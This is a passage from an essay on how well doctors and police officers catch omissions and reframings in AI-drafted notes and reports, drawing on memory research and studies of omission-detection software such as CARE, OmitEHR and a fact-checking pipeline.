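| Content changed | 62 to 67% | 47 to 50% |
| Words given to the wrong speaker | 35 to 42% | 27 to 34% |
| Prompted answer made to look spontaneous, or the reverse | 30 to 32% | 20 to 25% |
| Nothing changed | 25 to 30% | |

(Each range covers two groups of 12 mothers. One group had known before the talk that a memory test would follow, which made no significant difference.)

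The detection rates look worse when compared with the false alarms in the last row. Mothers flagged passages with a disguised prompt only about three or four percentage points more often than passages with nothing wrong. The gap was about 11 points for swapped speakers and 37 for changed content. Some of the mothers who correctly explained a disguised prompt must have remembered it, but others may have reasoned that a four-year-old rarely says so much without being asked.

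The mothers' free recall had the same weakness. They recalled 35 percent of the details they had learned about the play session, but only 16 or 17 percent of the questions they had asked. During the session, a man came in looking for his fire hat. Twelve mothers learned this only after the researchers prompted them to ask and then brought out the hat. Six of the 12 later recalled the man, but only two of those six mentioned the prompting.

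Bruck and colleagues, who were concerned about testimony, give an example that shows why the questions matter. A child's statement that "The man with a moustache touched me" is strong evidence if she is answering "What happened at school today?", but much weaker if she has already denied it twice and heard a string of leading questions. A report that contains only her statement is accurate in both cases but doesn't show which one occurred.

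This kind of change is common in AI summaries, since leaving out questions and joining up answers is an ordinary way to condense a conversation. The mothers' results should apply fairly well to these summaries. The mothers read transcripts, whose unchanged wording could jog their memory, and they knew to look for changes. Both should have made their task easier than Dr. Lee's. But keeping a small child on the subject takes effort, so a doctor who questions an adult may remember her questions better than the mothers did.

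### Who said it

Observers also have trouble reporting who said what. Hope and colleagues had 40 people watch a film of five activists planning an attack, as if they were undercover officers at the meeting. Fifteen minutes later, those who wrote a free account reported an average of 8.1 correct points in their own words. They matched an average of 0.95 statements to the right speaker, although the instructions had asked them to say who said what.

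They might have got the other speakers right too, but they had been told not to guess. A second group, who arranged their memories along a timeline, averaged 4.1 correct attributions. In a later experiment with three short film clips and a delay of about five days, the averages were 3.2 for free accounts and 8.2 for timelines. People seem to know more about who spoke than they write down unprompted, but even with help they attribute only some of what they remember.

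None of these people took part in the conversation. Taking part should help Dr. Lee work out who said what in a two-person talk, because she knows which remarks a doctor would make. But that knowledge can also mislead her. In an experiment published in 2000, people were more likely to credit a statement about the law to a lawyer than to a doctor. If Ortiz had suggested that her blood pressure was causing the headaches, a draft that credited Dr. Lee with the idea would look natural.

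Speaking may also weaken memory for the context of a remark. Hope and colleagues cite a study of pairs in conversation (Fischer, Schult and Steffens, 2015) in which people remembered information better when they had said it, but remembered its context better when they had heard it. Dr. Lee might remember telling a patient to cut down on ibuprofen but be less sure which patient it was.

### John Dean and the million dollars

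Memory for gist can be right about what happened but wrong about emphasis. In June 1973, former White House lawyer John Dean testified to the Senate about his conversations with President Nixon. He said he could "very vividly recall" Nixon leaning over to an aide and remarking that "a million dollars is no problem," referring to money to pay blackmail. Tapes of the conversations later came to light, and in 1981 the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared two of them with Dean's testimony.

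Nixon had not used those words. He had said that "you could get a million dollars," that it could be in cash, and that he knew where to get it. Dean also got the date wrong by eight days. Neisser concluded that Dean's memory was distorted, self-serving and wrong in many details, but right about the fundamental facts.

Dean's version differs from the tape much as a reframed summary differs from a transcript. Nixon did discuss raising a million dollars, but "no problem" sounds more casual than what he said. Had an AI summary contained Dean's wording, he would presumably have approved it confidently. One man's testimony under political pressure can't show how common such errors are, but it does show that even a vivid memory of an important conversation can shift its meaning.

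### Which shifts a reviewer is likely to catch

Putting the memory research together gives a different prediction for each kind of change:

| Change in the summary | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The content is reversed or replaced | Often noticed | Tested by Bruck and colleagues |
| A remark goes to the wrong speaker | Often missed | Tested by Bruck and colleagues |
| A prompted answer looks volunteered | Mostly missed | Tested by Bruck and colleagues |
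| A guess becomes a fact | Often missed | Inferred from memory for wording |
| A plan or withdrawn option becomes an event | Depends on the outcome | Inferred from memory for gist |
| The tone or emphasis changes | Mostly missed, except for remarks with personal force | Inferred from Keenan's study and the Dean case |

Even the tested predictions come from transcripts, and from one small experiment.

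A plan recorded as done should be among the easier reframings to catch, because it conflicts with what the doctor knows she did. If the draft records an ECG that never took place, she may also wonder where the result is. The error is harder to catch if she reads the note after the patient has had the test, because then only the timing is wrong. It is less certain that she would notice a withdrawn option recorded as if it still stood. The doctor who chose an arm brace would have to remember that it replaced the thumb splint, not just that both came up.

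People may or may not notice a change in tone. If a colleague insults someone in a meeting and the summary describes him as "raising concerns," the target will probably remember the insult. Nobody is likely to remember an instruction about weight gain that well. The changes in Rickman's summaries would be even harder to notice, because "health complications" doesn't contradict a reviewer's memory of a chest infection.

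### When clinicians change the wording

Reviewers catch some changes in certainty. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes clinicians who changed "due to" to "likely due to," and "no retinal or optic nerve disease" to "no obvious" disease. These edits don't show how many such statements the clinicians missed.

The edits may not depend on memory, either. Dr. Lee can see that the draft states the cause of the headaches too confidently by asking herself what she believes now, even if she doesn't remember saying "might." This check is useful, but it compares the note with the medical evidence, not the conversation. If Ortiz's headaches clear up when her blood pressure falls, Dr. Lee will believe the diagnosis, and the draft will look right to her even though it misreports what she told Ortiz.

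Billing, however, can give doctors a reason to leave a firm diagnosis unchanged. Clinicians quoted in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* edited drafts partly to meet coding requirements, which depend on how specific the diagnosis is.

Sometimes a clinician notices a reframing and likes it. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician asked whether the patient could hear any voices, and the scribe wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations." The clinician remembered the original question and called the new wording "a very good interpretation." The wording is normal in psychiatry, but a later reader can't tell from it how the clinician phrased the question or how thoroughly they asked.

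Clinicians also change the meaning of notes themselves. Some who softened overconfident diagnoses also removed phrases such as "which she believes are related to her thyroid condition," or replaced them with facts they could verify, such as the current dose of a thyroid drug. The edited note may be more useful for prescribing, but it no longer includes the patient's own explanation, and she may be the only person who would notice.

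## What makes a check from memory catch more?

No experiment seems to have compared different ways of checking a summary from memory. The evidence for remedies that need no recording is therefore indirect, though most of them take little effort. Researchers have tested software that uses a transcript to find omissions, and so far it misses most of them.

### Remembering before reading

After Ortiz leaves, Dr. Lee could spend a minute listing what mattered before she opens the draft: morning headaches, stopped her pills, 158 over 94, less ibuprofen, readings at home. By checking each item on her list against the draft, she can notice that it leaves out the stopped pills, even if reading the draft first would have made her forget them. Starting from memory and then checking the page also seemed to help people notice missing parts of drawings.

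The list can only include what she remembers, and even the same-day accounts in *MEMCONS* contained only a quarter of the conversation. Recalling some points may also make related ones harder to recall, just as reading the draft can. But she would choose points because she thinks they matter, rather than because the software kept them.

In the closest test, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes* (Talwalkar, 2026), 104 first-year students at Yale's medical school each examined an actor playing a patient and wrote a note. Forty-seven of them then received an AI scribe's note on the same visit and used both notes to write a third. Twenty-six of the 47 agreed that the AI note left out important details.

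That share is high, but it reflects the students' opinions, and nobody checked their complaints against the recording. The students could also use any resources they liked for their first note, so it wasn't purely a test of memory. Every student wrote a note before seeing the AI's, so we can't tell how many would have noticed gaps without that step.

The combined notes were no better than the students' own. Most of the first notes had scored close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement. Nine of the 12 weakest students improved and 8 of the 12 strongest got worse, but chance alone tends to produce that pattern when the same people are scored twice.

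Seeing the AI note may even have made one section worse. The number of students with a fully acceptable chief complaint, the short statement of why the patient came, fell from 21 to 16 after they saw it. A full score required the duration of the symptoms, which only 8 of the 47 AI notes gave in that section. Talwalkar thinks the AI's brevity is the likely cause. If so, some students had the right detail in their own note and dropped it. Remembering first won't help Dr. Lee if she then assumes the software had a good reason to leave something out.

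Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that police officers should follow the same order, giving their own account before they see any video or AI draft. One reason is that later information can change a memory. Another is that an officer's own account is separate evidence, while a report drafted from the camera's audio merely repeats the recording.

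A full account from memory would take up most of the time the scribe saves the doctor. Stanley suggests that officers dictate their account and let software transcribe and tidy it. Dr. Lee could similarly dictate her five points in well under a minute.

### During the visit and right after it

Dr. Lee could also check the draft before the next patient comes in, since the software is fast enough. O'Kane and colleagues report that scribes took about a minute to draft a note on a 15-minute visit, and that clinicians in simulations needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit one. For a doctor with 20 patients, the editing adds up to an hour and a half a day. It would take as long in the evening but wouldn't keep patients waiting.

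It is uncertain whether checking within minutes is better than checking within hours. A delay of two days made little difference in the experiments by Sagana and colleagues, but their participants had only one film to remember. A doctor who checks right away may benefit mainly because she hasn't yet seen another patient with headaches whom she could confuse with Ortiz. If she has to wait until the evening, she can get some of this benefit by making her list right after the visit and using it later.

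Dr. Lee can also make the conversation itself easier to check. O'Kane and colleagues advise clinicians to restate key details aloud to confirm them. If Dr. Lee says, "So you stopped the pills ten days ago," Ortiz can correct her, and the scribe has a second chance to record the answer. Dr. Lee has also now said the fact herself, and people remember their own words slightly better than other people's. Restating a detail takes a few seconds, but nobody appears to have tested whether it reduces omissions in the final note.

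### A list of expected topics

A checklist saves the reviewer from thinking of topics unprompted. O'Kane and colleagues suggest one for dentists who review AI drafts. It covers tooth numbers, left and right, diagnosis, consent, medication, units, and advice on when to come back. They don't report testing it.

The wording of the items probably matters. Asking "Is the medication section complete?" won't help Dr. Lee much if the ibuprofen makes the section look finished, but asking "Is she taking what you prescribed?" directs Dr. Lee to the one missing answer.

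The scribe could also print the checklist in the draft, with "not discussed" beside every topic it found nothing about. Ortiz's draft would then contain the line "Blood pressure medication: not discussed." This turns an omission into a false statement, and Dr. Lee only has to recognize that it is false. In the simple model from earlier, whose inputs are partly guessed, her chance of catching the error would rise from 21 percent to as much as 63 percent. However, the draft would be longer, with many true but dull lines that she may learn to skip.

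Axon's police software, Draft One, already has something similar. It turns body camera audio into a draft report. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the draft contains bracketed INSERT statements where the audio lacked necessary information, and officers can't submit a report until they have dealt with all of them. But the brackets mark only the gaps the software has identified, so if somebody mentioned a fact and the software dropped it, there may be no bracket.

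Like headings, a checklist covers only the topics its designers expected. The fault tree experiment suggests that a reviewer who has ticked every box may also be less likely to wonder what else is missing.

### Asking a second participant

Ortiz was there too, so Dr. Lee could ask her to read the draft before she leaves. If each has a 25 percent chance of noticing an omission, and their chances are independent, both will miss it 56 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75), and at least one will notice it the other 44 percent.

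If the two tend to forget the same things, the gain is smaller. The general rule is to add the two detection rates and subtract the share of omissions that both people catch:

| Assumption | Noticed by at least one |
|---|---|
| 25% each, independent | 44% |
| 25% each, with the extra overlap that Brown-Schmidt and colleagues found in partners' recall | About 40% |
| 25% each, and both notice exactly the same omissions | 25% |
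| 15% each, independent | 28% |

The last row shows what could happen if each person relies on the other and reads less carefully. Two careless readers would be hardly better than one careful reader. If five meeting participants each had an independent 25 percent chance of catching an omission, there would be a 76 percent chance that at least one of them caught it. But each participant could easily leave the checking to the other four.

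False alarms add up in the same way. If two readers each wrongly object to one correct draft in ten, independently of each other, at least one of them will object to about 19 percent of correct drafts. Without a recording, there may be no way to tell who is right.

Ortiz is a particularly useful second reader for facts about her own life, because she knows them without having to remember the visit. She should probably say what she expects to find in the note before Dr. Lee goes through it with her. Otherwise they both start from the same incomplete text, and hearing Dr. Lee recall part of the visit could make the rest harder for Ortiz to remember. This would take a few minutes of the appointment and be somewhat awkward for a patient who doesn't like to correct her doctor.

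### Squirrels in the police report

A check of any kind fails if the reviewer doesn't read the draft. Police departments that use Draft One can switch on a setting that adds absurd sentences to each draft, which the officer must remove before submitting the report. Examples in Axon's guide include a spy network of highly trained squirrels and a game of rock-paper-scissors that decides the suspect's fate.

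Few departments seem to want this option. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that most agencies had declined it, and Westword (2025), a Denver newspaper, also reports that not every department uses it. The safeguards can also fail. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, found that Axon had told a Colorado police department that a bug had let officers get around them at least three times.

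An officer who deletes the inserted sentence about squirrels has shown that he looked at it. He didn't need to remember the incident, since anyone could see that the sentence doesn't belong. Yet he then signs a default statement that the report matches his recollection. The setting only adds text, so it doesn't test whether he would notice that a witness's answer is missing.

Axon also lets departments require officers to change between 10 and 40 percent of the words. Moving or deleting words counts towards the total, so an officer could meet the requirement by making the report less complete.

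Hardly any clinic today knows how often its doctors notice omissions from draft summaries. To measure this, a clinic would have to remove true information from some drafts. It could delete one important fact from an occasional draft, see whether the doctor restores it, and put it back automatically if she doesn't. If doctors restored 30 facts in 100 such tests, the clinic would know that their detection rate for omissions of this kind was around 30 percent, give or take nine points.

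Deletions are harder to prepare than squirrels. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact was still somewhere in the note or because the note no longer read naturally. Patients could also be harmed if the automatic repair fails, and doctors may resent software that deliberately makes their notes worse. A clinic could avoid both problems by running the test on notes from practice visits, but doctors would probably read those more carefully than usual.

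### Asking software what is missing

If a transcript exists, a second AI model can be asked whether the note leaves anything out, but the eight AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested were much worse at noticing omissions than added or altered content. Even with a correct note for comparison, they gave the incomplete note the lower score little more often than chance (paired discrimination of 0.50 to 0.63, where 0.50 is chance).

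In practice, a judge has no correct note to compare with. When the judges assessed one note at a time, the two that caught the most omissions flagged 40 to 42 percent of the notes with an omission, but also 32 percent of the notes with nothing wrong.

The same weakness appears outside medicine. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of it removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The best model scored 71 percent on a measure that penalizes both missed lines and wrongly listed ones. When the researchers added lines from Harry Potter instead of removing text, the three models they tested found nearly all of the added lines in the poems and most in the code.

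All these models are now well out of date, but the proposed explanation is still relevant. Language models use a mechanism called attention to look up the parts of a text that matter for their task. A missing line, unlike an added one, leaves nothing to look up. When Fu and colleagues put a marker wherever they had removed a line, scores rose by 35.7 percent on average. An auditor can't add such markers to a medical note without already knowing what is missing.

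Dr. Lee's problem is that she forgets what Ortiz said, whereas the model misses things even though it has the full text of the conversation. Asking for more care doesn't solve this. Fox and colleagues tried changing the judge's instructions, having it answer eight times and letting another program rewrite its prompt, and none of this produced a usable detector.

What helped was to replace the open question with many small ones. Fox's team built a series of steps, or pipeline, to do this:

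1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades how much each remaining one matters.
3. A model checks each fact against the note and decides whether it is there.
4. The software flags the note if any fact graded as critical is absent.

For Ortiz's visit, the model would then have something specific to look for. It would check whether the note says that she stopped her blood pressure pills, rather than whether anything is missing.

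Giving a judge a list of facts helped only slightly when the judge still gave one overall score, raising paired discrimination from 0.57 to 0.63. It reached 0.79 when the judge gave a separate verdict on each fact. Averaging those verdicts would lose most of the benefit, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average, so the last step checks whether any single critical fact is missing.

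The team's second method uses one long prompt that tells a model to list the facts and then check them. It works only if the model has plenty of room to reason first. (The eight simple judges had none. With more reasoning, one of them improved from 0.57 to 0.67, so their results understate what a simple judge can do.)

The pipeline caught 24.6 percent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the complete ones. The single prompt caught 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent. The table applies these rates to 1,000 notes, of which 154 have an omission, as in the census of three scribes:

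| Method | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged | Incomplete notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 38 | 23 | 116 |
| Single prompt | 57 | 52 | 97 |

Both methods would miss most of the incomplete notes, and nearly half of the single prompt's flags would be wrong. Both did better on omissions graded as critical, catching 40 and 59 percent of them. A clinic might also get different results, because the single prompt's cut-off worked on the test notes but failed on real notes from commercial scribes until the team reset it.

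The single prompt costs about five cents a note, and the pipeline costs about ten times as much if each visit has only one note. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, whereas with the single prompt the doctor gets only a low score and has to find the omission herself. Naming the fact is especially useful to someone who relies on memory, because she can recognize that Ortiz mentioned the pills without having to recall them.

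Both methods miss most omissions in which a fact is absent from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. The single prompt caught 4 of 57 and the pipeline's rule caught none. Software that checks only whether the note mentions the fact will correctly find that it does, and so won't flag the omission.

### Flags and the people who read them

Bedi and colleagues' system, CARE, highlights sentences in the source that seem important and absent from the summary. In their study, clinicians found 50.4 percent of the omissions without the highlights and 79.0 percent with them, and the reviews with highlights took no longer.

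The 79.0 percent includes every omission that CARE highlighted, even if the clinician did not act on it. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose only to 60.3 percent, an increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). When the team used software to compare the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without CARE. So the study shows that CARE flagged many omissions the clinicians would have missed, but not that it made the final summaries more complete.

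The result is also a real example of two reviewers missing different things. CARE flagged 56.7 percent of the omissions and the clinicians marked 60.3 percent. Together they found 79.0 percent, close to the 83 percent or so expected if the two had been independent. A person and a program may therefore complement each other well, although these clinicians could see CARE's flags and search the source text.

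Flags also take effort to read. At the team's chosen level of risk, CARE highlighted 29 percent of the sentences in doctor-patient conversations and more than 60 percent of those in long hospital records. A doctor who has to reread most of a record may ignore the flags.

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) tried to make the flags more selective by learning from what doctors choose to include. They trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays, each with the staff's notes and a clinician's summary. For a new stay, the model picks the 100 sentences a clinician would most likely include, and a language model checks which of them the AI summary lacks.

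Two doctors reviewed the ten most likely omissions for each of 25 AI summaries, without knowing which system had suggested them. At least one doctor agreed with 56.4 percent of OmitEHR's suggestions, compared with 33.2 percent of those from a system that prompted a language model to identify what was important. Both doctors agreed with 28.4 percent of OmitEHR's suggestions and 6.8 percent of the other system's. OmitEHR took under 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents per summary.

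These percentages show how often a flag was right, not how many omissions the system found. Nobody read the full records to look for the rest. OmitEHR was also built for hospital records, and a version for conversations would need a large collection of transcripts with human-written notes. It would probably learn the note-writers' habits too. Clinicians in the Veterans Affairs study often left out stress and trouble at home that patients had brought up. A model trained on their notes might not flag a summary that left out Ortiz's worry about her sister's stroke.

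### Keeping the recording for a while

All of these detectors need a transcript, and a doctor who doubts the transcript needs the audio. Existing rules range from storing no audio to keeping everything for 90 days or longer. Keeping recordings for a short time would let Dr. Lee settle a disagreement with Ortiz and let a clinic find out how many omissions its doctors miss.

Patients may not like being recorded by an AI scribe. O'Kane and colleagues describe research in which 81.6 percent of patients consented to one after a brief explanation, but only 55.3 percent did after a fuller explanation that covered data storage and the companies involved. Some patients also said they would censor themselves while the scribe was running. O'Kane and colleagues favor automatic deletion where appropriate.

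Self-censorship could cause the omissions that the recording is meant to prevent. If Ortiz doesn't want a company to know that she stopped her pills, she may not tell Dr. Lee. The fact will then be missing from the note, the transcript and Dr. Lee's memory, so no check can restore it.

But nobody seems to have tested whether patients' candor depends on how long the clinic keeps the recording. Patients in the consent study heard about storage and corporate involvement together, so we can't attribute the drop to either one. A patient who dislikes being overheard by software may hold back even if the clinic deletes the audio within the hour. Immediate deletion would then give up the benefits of a recording without making patients more open. If patients mainly fear a leak or a lawsuit years later, a firm promise to delete the recording after a few days might reassure most of them.

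Until someone does, the best compromise is probably to keep the recording until the doctor has finished checking, for a few days at most, which is close to what Misrai and colleagues suggest. The software could search for omissions in that time, since this takes seconds or minutes. Patients should be able to have recording switched off for part of a visit, and O'Kane and colleagues advise clinics to decide in advance which sensitive conversations they won't record. The main drawback is that patients who find a mistake weeks later would no longer have the recording as evidence.

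Keeping the AI's first draft is a separate choice. In 2025, EFF criticized Axon for storing no drafts, which made it impossible to tell what officers had changed. An Axon manager had explained that the company wanted to spare its customers "disclosure headaches." Axon's guide now describes an option to keep the original drafts. The company added the option to comply with new laws, and it is off by default. A stored draft shows which errors the reviewer corrected, but it can't reveal a fact that both the software and the reviewer missed.
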